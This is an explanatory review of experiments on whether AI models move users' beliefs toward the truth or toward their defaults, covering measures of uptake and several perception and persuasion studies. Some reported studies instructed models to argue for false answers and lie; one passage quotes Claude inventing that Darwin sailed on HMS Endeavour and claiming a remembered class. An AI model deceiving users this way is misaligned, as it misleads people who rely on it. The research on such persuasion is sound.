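# Does an AI move its users toward the truth or toward its own default answers? How experiments tell the two apart

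## Why a shift toward the AI's answer can mean two things

Conversational AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary language and can keep defending an answer when the user objects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. Researchers have begun to measure how these conversations affect people's beliefs. They typically ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk with a model, and then ask again. Participants often end up closer to the model's answer than they began, but comparing their ratings before and after doesn't show why.

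A woman with a heavy cold believes that antibiotics will shorten it. She asks a chatbot, reads that viruses cause colds while antibiotics act on bacteria, and drops the idea. Her new belief is correct, but it is also the answer the chatbot gives nearly everyone who asks. Perhaps she followed the explanation, in which case a chatbot arguing for antibiotics would have had a harder time persuading her. Or perhaps she accepted the answer because the chatbot gave it, and would have been just as sure of the opposite if the chatbot had said that instead. Her own account may not help much. In the conceptual paper *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) point out that someone who relies on an AI system's output to form a belief can still feel that the view is entirely their own.

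A model's default is the answer, slant or emphasis it gives when nobody has told it which side to take. Models have defaults on matters of fact and value, and researchers can measure them. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two questionnaires before and after dialogue, one about worldviews and one about the general character of the world. On the one about the world's character, the models largely kept their order relative to one another. But the answers themselves changed, and on the worldview survey several models shifted the same way, toward moral relativism and away from mechanistic explanation. A default is therefore a tendency under particular conditions, and an experimenter who wants to study its effect has to record which answers users received. Users converge on the default when they move toward it because the model gives it, whether or not it is right.

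### Beliefs that track the truth

The alternative is that the woman's belief follows the facts. Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from a book of 1981, worked out what that would require. Nozick wanted to know what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge, and proposed two conditions about what would happen if things were different:

- Variance: if the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
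- Adherence: if the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls the conditions variance and adherence, gives an example of a belief that fails each one. Smith reads in the tea leaves that the cat is on the mat, and it is. But Smith would have formed the same belief from the leaves if the cat had been elsewhere, so the belief fails variance. Jones believes that it is Friday whenever a colleague wears a green shirt. If the colleague wore red one Friday, Jones would not believe it was Friday, so the belief fails adherence.

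This idea also gives a usable definition for changes of belief. A change of belief tracks the truth if the person would not have moved the same way had the truth been different.

One of Nozick's hard cases resembles the situation of a trusting chatbot user. A man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and it satisfies variance because he would not hold it outside the tank. But it fails adherence, because he could easily have been in the tank without believing it. The operators "could have produced any belief", and he would have accepted whichever one they chose. A user who accepts every answer depends in a similar way on whoever writes the model's instructions.

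The comparison depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the facts being different. Nozick required the person to use the same method in both situations, to handle the case of a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed it, but by trusting relatives instead of by looking. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, objects that nothing in the theory settles how broadly to describe a method. This matters in practice for chatbot users. If the method is "asking a well-informed chatbot", then in a world where antibiotics did cure colds, the chatbot would presumably recommend them, and even a wholly credulous user would end up right. If the method is instead "believing whatever this chatbot answers", the possibilities to consider include the same chatbot giving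 a wrong answer in the actual world, which the credulous user would also believe.

Most epistemologists now reject variance as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). One objection is that it seems to imply that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This is a problem for a theory of knowledge, but much less of one for a description of what a change of belief depends on. Another objection does matter for measurement, which is that an all-or-nothing test is too strict because ordinary judgement has a margin of error. Someone who sees a man of six foot ten surely knows that he is over six feet tall, even if they would have misjudged a man half an inch under six feet. Experiments avoid this problem by measuring how often people accept true answers and how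 often they accept false ones.

### Two groups with the same uptake

Suppose a model and its users disagree on a set of two-option questions. The model is right on 80% of them, and the users are right on the other 20%. People in group A adopt the model's answer 60% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. People in group B adopt it 50% of the time, whether or not it is right.

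Out of 100 disagreements with the AI, group A switches to a right answer 48 times and to a wrong one twice, while group B switches to a right answer 40 times and to a wrong one 10 times. Both groups switch 50 times and become more accurate, A by 46 points and B by 30. A researcher who saw only group B's results might well conclude that its members can recognise a good answer, although they switch half the time whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

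An experimenter could instead decide by coin toss which option the model argues for, so that the model is right on half of the disagreements and wrong on the other half. If the groups keep their habits, group A gains 25 points and group B gains nothing.

| Per 100 disagreements | A, model right on 80% | B, model right on 80% | A, coin toss | B, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, person switches | 48 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
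| Model right, person stays | 32 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Model wrong, person switches | 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Model wrong, person stays | 18 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Net gain in right answers | +46 | +30 | +25 | 0 |

Three quantities describe the example. Uptake is the share of people who adopt the model's answer after having disagreed with it. Write T for uptake when the model argues for a true answer and F for uptake when it argues for a false one. Then:

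Truth discrimination = T − F

Average pull = (T + F) / 2

Group A has a truth discrimination of 50 points and an average pull of 35%. Group B has a truth discrimination of zero and an average pull of 50%.

Accuracy depends on a further number, the share q of disagreements on which the model is right. In that share of cases, the people who switch (T of them) correct a mistake. In the remaining 1 − q, the people who switch (F of them) give up a right answer. Hence:

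Net accuracy change = qT − (1 − q)F

This can be rewritten as (2q − 1) × average pull + ½ × truth discrimination. Of group A's 46 points, 21 come from pull and 25 from discrimination. All 30 of group B's points come from pull. The pull term is zero when q is one half, which is why the coin toss separates the groups cleanly. When q is below one half, the pull term is negative. With a model that is right on only 30% of disagreements, group A would still gain 11 points, but group B would lose 20.

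Research on AI advice has often reported only numbers that cannot separate such groups. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people switched after seeing the advice. Neither figure shows whether people switched when they should have. About half of the studies used a newer pair of measures that does. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switched to the right answer, among those who began with a wrong answer and received right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who kept their answer, among those who began with a right answer and received wrong advice. In a two-option task these are T and 1 − F, so truth discrimination equals their sum minus one.

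To measure a shift, an experiment has to record the person's answer before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the person and the model agree from the start, researchers cannot tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the model.

A person who adopted every answer from the model, which is right on 80% of disagreements, would gain 60 points, more than group A's 46. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person. It splits the shortfall from ideal performance into a loss from following the AI at the wrong rate and a loss from following it on the wrong questions. If the questions contain enough evidence to tell every right answer from every wrong one, the best possible gain is 80 points, and the best possible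 while following the model half the time is 50. Both groups therefore lose 30 points by following too rarely. Group A loses another 4 by following on the wrong questions, and group B loses another 20.

### When deference is reasonable

Deferring fully works so well in the example because a good adviser's opinion is itself evidence. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) begins with a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation without first reading the medical literature, and few people would call that patient gullible.

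Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the reasonable move. Suppose a person thinks a claim 30% likely to be true, and an adviser known to be right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike, calls it true. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true and the adviser calls 24 of them true. The other 70 are false, and the adviser wrongly calls 14 of those true. So 24 of the 38 claims that the adviser calls true really are true:

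(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The person should move from 30% to about 63% without examining any arguments. If the woman with the cold had good reason to think her chatbot was reliable on medical questions, she could reasonably have changed her mind in the same way.

But how the person should update depends on the adviser being right 80% of the time. An adviser who flips a coin should leave the person at 30%, and one who is right only 20% of the time should push the person down to about 10%. Deference tracks the truth only through source calibration, which means relying more on an adviser that has been reliable than on one that has not. Barrington illustrates its absence with a patient who chooses a medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited but that, by an extraordinary coincidence, is accurate. The patient's belief follows the facts, but the patient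 had no good reason to trust the test. Someone who defers to every chatbot and happens to be using a good one is in much the same position, and their beliefs will become less accurate if a worse model replaces it.

Users seldom know how reliable an adviser is, so they have to estimate it. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares ways of doing so. In one model, taken from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose our person thinks the adviser is 60% likely to be the reliable kind. Counting a random source's lucky guesses, the person again expects 80% of the adviser's answers to be right, and the claim's probability again rises from 30% to 63%. But their trust in the adviser falls from 60% to about 47%, because the adviser asserted something that seemed unlikely.

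People do seem to reason roughly like this. Collins and colleagues gave participants short claims, some expected and some surprising, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. They attributed each claim to a more or less credible source, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants gave more weight to claims from more credible sources, and they judged sources less credible when the claims were unexpected.

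People who judge an adviser by plausibility are judging it against their existing beliefs. A person who is badly wrong about medicine will rate a good medical adviser poorly and prefer one who shares the mistake. *Knowledge through social networks* describes a cruder alternative, which is to assume that unknown sources are right at some fixed rate, say 66% of the time. This avoids the circular reasoning but cannot tell one source from another. Outside feedback works better where it is available. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to rely more on accurate models than on inaccurate ones only when they saw the right answer after each conversation, and people may never get such feedback on historical or political questions.

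Researchers therefore have to test separately whether people respond to the evidence and whether they respond to the reliability of the source. They test responses to evidence by assigning the model's stance at random, as Jones and colleagues did with reasoning questions and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The model's stance then gives people no clue about which answer is right, so any ability to tell true answers from false ones has to come from the content of the conversation or from what they already knew. Researchers test responses to the source by varying the adviser's track record and checking whether people follow its advice more when that record is better.

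A poor score on the test of evidence does not show that people's everyday trust in chatbots is foolish. Participants are used to chatbots that are mostly right, so trusting them may have served people well before an experimenter made the chatbot wrong half of the time. Accepting many false answers does show that these people are exposed if a model goes wrong. A good score, in turn, may overstate how well people catch mistakes, because a model may defend an assigned falsehood clumsily. Jones and colleagues observed that their advisers struggled to keep some incorrect positions coherent. People might find it harder to catch the mistakes a model makes by default, which it may defend more fluently.

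These experiments often use three standard safeguards. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the AI, so that the groups do not differ systematically in anything else. A control group answers the same questions without the AI's advice, which shows how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Researchers also preregister their hypotheses and analysis before they analyse the data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards.

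### Questions without an answer key

Guingrich and colleagues imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British chain. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and gradually comes to seem like a Waitrose sort of person. Months later, a friend mentions that ALDI is cheaper and that most of their circle shops there. ALDI would have suited the newcomer's priorities better.

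Which shop to prefer is a value-laden question because the answer depends partly on what a person values, so no answer key can settle it. The same is true of questions about taxation or abortion, where more is at stake. Average pull can still be measured without an answer key. Suppose newcomers rate their preference from 0 (certainly ALDI) to 100 (certainly Waitrose), and a coin toss decides whether each talks with a model that argues for Waitrose or one that argues for ALDI. If the two groups then average 64 and 44 respectively, the gap is 20 points. Average pull on opinions is half of that gap, here 10 points, because the gap contains a push in each direction.

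Truth discrimination can't be measured here, since T and F have no meaning until somebody can label one of the answers true. A control group doesn't solve this problem. Suppose newcomers who talked with no model average 60, so that the case for ALDI moved people by 16 points and the case for Waitrose by only 4. This looks rather like discrimination, but the difference might just as well reflect a better script for ALDI, or less room to move toward Waitrose among people who already leaned that way.

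This argument doesn't assume that there are no truths about values. Nozick rejected a simpler theory of knowledge, in which the fact itself must cause the belief, partly because it left little room for ethical knowledge. The practical problem is that experimenters have no answer key that people on both sides would accept. They can still score the factual parts of a value-laden question. For example, they can check whether Waitrose charges more than ALDI, and a newcomer who got the prices wrong made a choice based on a false premise.

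For the remaining questions, researchers use two substitutes. One is a comparison source, such as a web search or a Wikipedia article on the same question. If the chatbot's users reach the same views as the article's readers, the chatbot has added little influence of its own. If they reach different views, the difference could come from the chatbot, a slant in the article, or both. The other substitute is a fair procedure. A deliberative poll, for instance, records what citizens think after they have read and discussed balanced briefings, and researchers can check whether a chatbot moves people in the same direction. This comparison depends on the quality of the procedure, and people who think the briefings are unbalanced will have no reason to accept the poll's result as a standard.

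## A perception task with biased and accurate algorithms

Someone who switches to an AI's answer may only be deferring to it, and might judge the next case as they would have before. To test whether an algorithm changed people's own judgement, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Nature Human Behaviour), asked for that judgement on every trial before showing the algorithm's answer. Their main experiments used quick perceptual questions, such as whether a set of faces was more sad or more happy on average, or what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. Both questions have a known correct answer, so the researchers could score each judgement against it.

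### The face task

The first 50 participants each judged 100 arrays of 12 faces, with each array shown for half a second. The faces came from a series of 50 images that blended from a sad expression to a happy one, so every array had a measurable average expression. In exactly half of the arrays, that average was more sad than happy. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias that came mostly from their early trials.

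Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. It classified 65% of new arrays as more sad, so a bias of 3 points had grown to 15. They traced the growth to noise in the training labels. Participants had been right only 63% of the time, and when labels are unreliable, a program can improve its predictions by favouring the more common label. They also trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The faces then gave no information about the label, so the best guess was always "more sad", and the network gave that answer for every array. When they used correct labels and switched 3% of them, the bias stayed at 3 points.

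Fifty new participants then worked with the network that had learned from human answers. They first did 150 trials alone, as a baseline, and then 300 trials with the algorithm. Each of these trials had three steps:

1. The participant saw an array and judged it.
2. The algorithm's answer to the same array appeared for two seconds.
3. The participant chose whether to change their own answer.

Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases where the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% of cases where it agreed. In another study, people who had no partner but could reconsider changed 4% of their answers.

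The 33% includes switches to both right and wrong answers, but switching can't have helped much on average. The network was right on 66% of arrays, hardly better than the first participants. If the new participants were about as accurate as the first, the network was right in only slightly more than half of its disagreements with them. Its accuracy and its share of "more sad" answers together imply that it classified about 81% of the sad arrays correctly, but only about half of the happy ones.

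The researchers were mainly interested in participants' first judgement of each array. Participants made it before seeing the algorithm's answer to that array, so they could not have been copying. At baseline, they judged 49.9% of arrays to be more sad. With the algorithm, the share in their first judgements rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from the baseline to the algorithm's 65%.

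Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, in which people bias an algorithm that then makes other people more biased. Their experiment covered one pass through the loop. They did not train a second network on the shifted judgements, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

### Human partners and swapped labels

To check whether people would drift this way toward any partner, the researchers replaced the network with humans. Another 50 people studied the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Fifty more participants then did the 300 trials, seeing these people's answers instead of the algorithm's. They changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements, and their first judgements did not drift significantly.

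But the human answers were also less biased than the network's, so this comparison doesn't show whether people responded to the answers themselves or to the belief that they came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50, falsely telling one that the network's answers came from a person and the other that the human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first judgements over baseline |
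|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants who believed that they were working with an AI changed their answers in about a third of disagreements, whether the answers they saw really came from the network or from people. But their first judgements, which a count of changed answers leaves out, moved more than twice as far when the answers came from the network.

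One explanation, which Glickman and Sharot set out in *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (2024), is that an AI's answers contain less random variation than a person's, so any pattern in them is easier to learn. They add that people credit AI with superior knowledge in some fields. But the human partner in the face task was unusually hard to learn from, because the researchers had drawn six answers from each of many people, while participants thought they were seeing one person's answers. One person with a steady 15-point bias might have influenced participants as much as the network did, but no group had such a partner.

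### Accurate, noisy and biased algorithms

In the second experiment, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The researchers had written fixed rules for all three but described them as AI. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average. The noisy one was also off by about 25 points on average, but in both directions.

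Participants again gave their own estimate first. They then decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer. They did this before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had to rely on their general impression of the algorithm. The table shows how their own estimates changed.

| | Average bias toward the right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
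| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 points | 13.5 points |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 points | 14.4 points |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |

Only the biased algorithm significantly shifted people's estimates to the right, and only the accurate one significantly reduced their errors. The noisy and biased algorithms were equally far from the truth on average, but the noisy one's errors largely cancelled out, so people had no consistent bias to learn from it.

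The effects were small, with participants moving 2 points toward an algorithm that was off by 25, but they grew with exposure. In two follow-ups with 50 people each, participants spent five blocks with a single algorithm. The biased algorithm shifted their estimates by 5 points on average, and the accurate one reduced their errors by 3.6.

The same kind of learning made people more accurate with one algorithm and more biased with another. The published procedure doesn't mention showing participants the correct percentage, so they could check an algorithm only against their own impression of the dots. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two influences were equally large, and conclude that people underestimated the effect of the biased algorithm. This conclusion is less certain than the shift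 in people's judgments, because a rise in bias and a fall in error have no natural common scale. One of the two scales Glickman and Sharot used divides the change in bias by the baseline bias, which was close to zero on average.

### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment came closest to testing a default. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of "a financial manager" without specifying sex or race. White men made up 85% of the results, although men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States.

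Before and after seeing such images, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. The 50 participants who saw the generated images chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group of 50 who saw abstract patterns called fractals chose the White man 28% of the time before and 27% after. The change differed significantly between the two groups.

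The control group shows that repeating the task did not cause the increase. But ordinary stock photos with the same mix of people might have had the same effect, so this comparison can't show that the AI mattered. The images also pushed participants in only one direction, toward the option they already chose most often.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes and recommendations that went against them, in four experiments with 782 participants. The task was about first impressions, and the recommendations used character descriptions generated by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes strengthened participants' existing bias, while those that went against them removed and effectively reversed it. The effect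 therefore depended on the direction of the advice, and participants were not simply expressing their old stereotypes more freely.

### What changed, and for how long

A rise in "more sad" judgements could mean that the faces had come to look sadder, or that participants now needed less evidence before answering "more sad". Signal detection theory, a standard framework in perception research, distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before giving a particular answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied it in an experiment with 290 people, comparing an AI that recommended answers with one designed around hypotheses. Participants performed equally well with both, but the recommendations lowered how much evidence they required and changed which errors they made. Participants in the face task may likewise have seen the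 faces much as before but needed less evidence to call them sad.

The shift in first judgements may also be temporary, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. They measured these judgements while the algorithm was still giving an answer on every trial, so some participants may have leaned toward the answer they expected to see next.

An earlier series of experiments included a phase without the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI labelled each picture, always wrongly for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and correctly for the rest. In one experiment, participants misclassified 35% of the samples the AI got wrong while they had the AI, and 18% after it was switched off. People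 who never had the AI misclassified about 5%. The bias also spread to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which participants classified in the AI's direction 58% of the time, compared with 43% in the unaided group. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was switched off.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found the effect again in an experiment with 243 people, with the AI now wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Participants who received no warning misclassified 35% of these samples with the AI and 24% after it was turned off. People who worked alone throughout misclassified 4% and 6% in the same two phases. Warning participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes hardly helped while the AI was on, as they still misclassified 32%. Once it was off, their error rate fell to 15%, which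 was not significantly different from the rate for people who had worked alone.

Most of the unwarned participants (81%) had noticed that the AI made mistakes. On average, those who noticed estimated its overall error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%, yet many still followed it on the samples where it was always wrong.

These experiments support Glickman and Sharot's main finding with a different task, although no other laboratory seems to have published a direct repeat of the face task. They also show that the bias can outlast the advice, but only over a period of minutes, because the whole 2026 session took about 13 minutes.

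The face and dot tasks were likely to make participants rely on the algorithm's advice. Participants had either half a second or one second to look, could not look again, and could earn a bonus of at most £2. The advice was a single word or number, so it gave them no reasoning to evaluate, unlike a conversation with a model that gives arguments for its answer.

Expertise may not offer much protection. Benk and Miller found experts just as susceptible as novices. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians had trouble learning from evidence that conflicted with an AI's suggestions. The AI had classified 60 patients as more or less likely to benefit from an unproven treatment, but the patients were fictitious, so no real patient was at risk there either.

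Advice seems to have had a less lasting effect in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with civilian lives at stake. Many participants who had at first followed an adviser moved back toward their original position after its second recommendation, especially when the adviser was human. Several had reluctantly accepted harm to civilians but later insisted again on protecting them. They had a principle to return to, unlike participants in the perception task, who had only briefly seen 12 faces.

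## Right and wrong advice on questions with known answers

Unlike the algorithms in the face and dot tasks, a chatbot gives reasons for its answers, which might help people notice when it is wrong. Two research teams tested this by having people discuss factual questions with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. They gave 888 of them a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for right answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. In many earlier comparisons,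 the humans had no such reward and may not have tried very hard.

The experiment randomly assigned the persuader an answer to defend on each question. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input might not help them. Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others paired a right answer with an invented one, such as Munch's The Scream and a painting called The Ballet of the Swan. The rest were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. In one chat, Claude had to argue that Darwin did not sail on the Beagle. It wrote that the ship was really HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

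A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. The table shows how often quiz takers were right and the difference, in percentage points, from people who worked alone. People who worked alone got 70.2% right in the main study and 75.3% in the follow-up.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
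|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. DeepSeek beat them only when it argued for wrong answers, and that comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier study.

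Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers ended up with Claude's answer 89% of the time when it defended the right answer and 46% when it defended the wrong one. Many quiz takers would have given the right answer anyway, so these are not uptake rates. But the trivia and invented-answer questions allow a rough estimate of uptake. About 80% of people working alone got these questions right, and Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when it defended the right answer and lowered it by about 19 when it defended the wrong one. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude was defending, then in every 100 people, 14 of the 20 who would have been wrong adopted the right answer, and 19 of the 80 who would have been right adopted the wrong one. This makes T about 70% and F about 24%, for a truth discrimination of 46 points and an average pull of 47%. The same calculation for the human persuaders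 gives about 29 points and 26%.

Much of this ability to tell right advice from wrong probably came from what people already knew. Few would have needed advice to choose between Neil Armstrong and an invented Lassie Armstrong. When the researchers dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly without help, quiz takers ended up with Claude's wrong answers 50% of the time instead of 46%.

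Even so, averaged over right and wrong advice, people who talked to Claude scored about 1.5 points lower than people who worked alone. The formula for net accuracy change explains how this can happen despite good truth discrimination. Claude was right on a random half of the questions, but when 80% of people are right to begin with, 100 questions produce about 10 disagreements in which Claude is right and 40 in which it is wrong. Claude was therefore right in only about a fifth of disagreements (q = 0.2), and the pull toward its answers lowered accuracy more than truth discrimination raised it. Yet people who talked to Claude were more confident, averaging 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people working alone.

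### Thirty reasoning questions

Jones and colleagues used harder questions. Their 30 two-option questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and participants got only about half right. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Another was when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10 (day 9).

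Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions, usually for about a minute each, with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. This adviser had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, build rapport, and lie if that helped.

In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by being right in all four, two or none, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of them and disagreed in the other two. Participants had been wrong on two of the four questions, so they could not judge the adviser by whether it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed, and it was right for about half of the participants, whatever its record. This let the researchers measure both source calibration and truth discrimination.

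In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The final question was one they had felt very unsure about. They switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They switched slightly more often to false answers (82%) than to true ones (76%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. This gives a truth discrimination of −6 points and an average pull of 79%. Accuracy on the final question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

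The adviser was not responsible for all of this switching. People who are barely sure of an answer might choose the other one if someone simply asked them again. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of such chance switches as:

(1 − c) / 2

Here c is the person's confidence before the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone who has no idea switches half the time. At a confidence of 0.21, the formula gives about 40%. The adviser that had been wrong four times in a row therefore persuaded people 21 percentage points more often than chance, still a significant effect.

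Chance switching raises T and F alike, so it inflates average pull but cannot create truth discrimination. The formula rests on an assumption about how people behave, and it may overstate chance switching. In the face task, people who could reconsider without a partner changed only 4% of their answers. Jones and colleagues could have measured the rate directly by asking another group the same questions twice with no adviser in between.

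### Learning from an adviser's record

Experiment 2 repeated the first experiment with 128 students but never revealed the right answers. The adviser that had always been wrong now persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, which rules out the explanation that the first two experiments had recruited different kinds of students. It also made persuasion harder. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was supposedly correct.

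Experiment 4 included 386 adults recruited online, and everyone seeking advice received feedback. It compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. The table shows how often people switched on the final question, and its last column is a simple measure of source calibration.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser with a worse record | Difference |
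|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 61% (always wrong) | 34 points |
| 2: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | No | 90% | 89% (always wrong) | 1 point |
| 3: GPT-4.5, confident participants | Yes | 67% | 21% (always wrong) | 46 points |
| 3: GPT-4.5, confident participants | No | 38% | 48% (always wrong) | −10 points |
| 3: Hint only | Yes | 25% | 6% (always wrong) | 19 points |
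| 3: Hint only | No | 19% | 16% (always wrong) | 3 points |
| 4: GPT-5, confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% (right half the time) | 35 points |
| 4: Human adviser, confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% (right half the time) | 6 points |

Without feedback, none of the differences was significant, including the 10 points by which the always-wrong adviser did better in Experiment 3. With feedback, people learned to discount both bad hints and bad conversations. They could therefore learn how good a source was without a conversation, but only if they found out when it had been wrong.

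In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one. During the first four conversations, they also adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer in only 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. But they followed both equally on the final question, so rejecting particular claims had not made them more sceptical of the adviser.

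Human advisers gained little from a perfect record, perhaps because they often explained right answers badly. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

Trust in the AI advisers started high. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the advisers had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, when they accounted for how often the first answers had been true, but they had not planned this comparison in advance.

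Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier of AI persuaders over time. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about a point with each question, while the human persuaders did not decline. Most of Claude's decline came when it defended wrong answers, where its success fell by 1.6 points per question. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they chose Claude's answer on 61% of later questions, compared with 73% otherwise.

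People who resist a false argument may be harder to persuade anyway, so this last comparison does not prove that they learned from the experience. But the quiz was easy enough for many people to catch Claude contradicting something they knew, which could have served as feedback. On Jones and colleagues' questions, by contrast, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a disagreement with the adviser was poor evidence of who was mistaken.

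People followed an always-wrong adviser 61% of the time. Whether that shows too much trust depends on their past experience. Someone with no earlier opinion of the adviser might put the chance that its fifth answer is right at one in six after four wrong ones. But someone whose past experience amounted to 20 answers, 18 of them right, would now have a total of 18 right out of 24 and would still expect the adviser to be right 75% of the time.

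Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much weight people gave their earlier opinions. In the study, 240 American adults checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with the same simulated AI assistant, which was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In each task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

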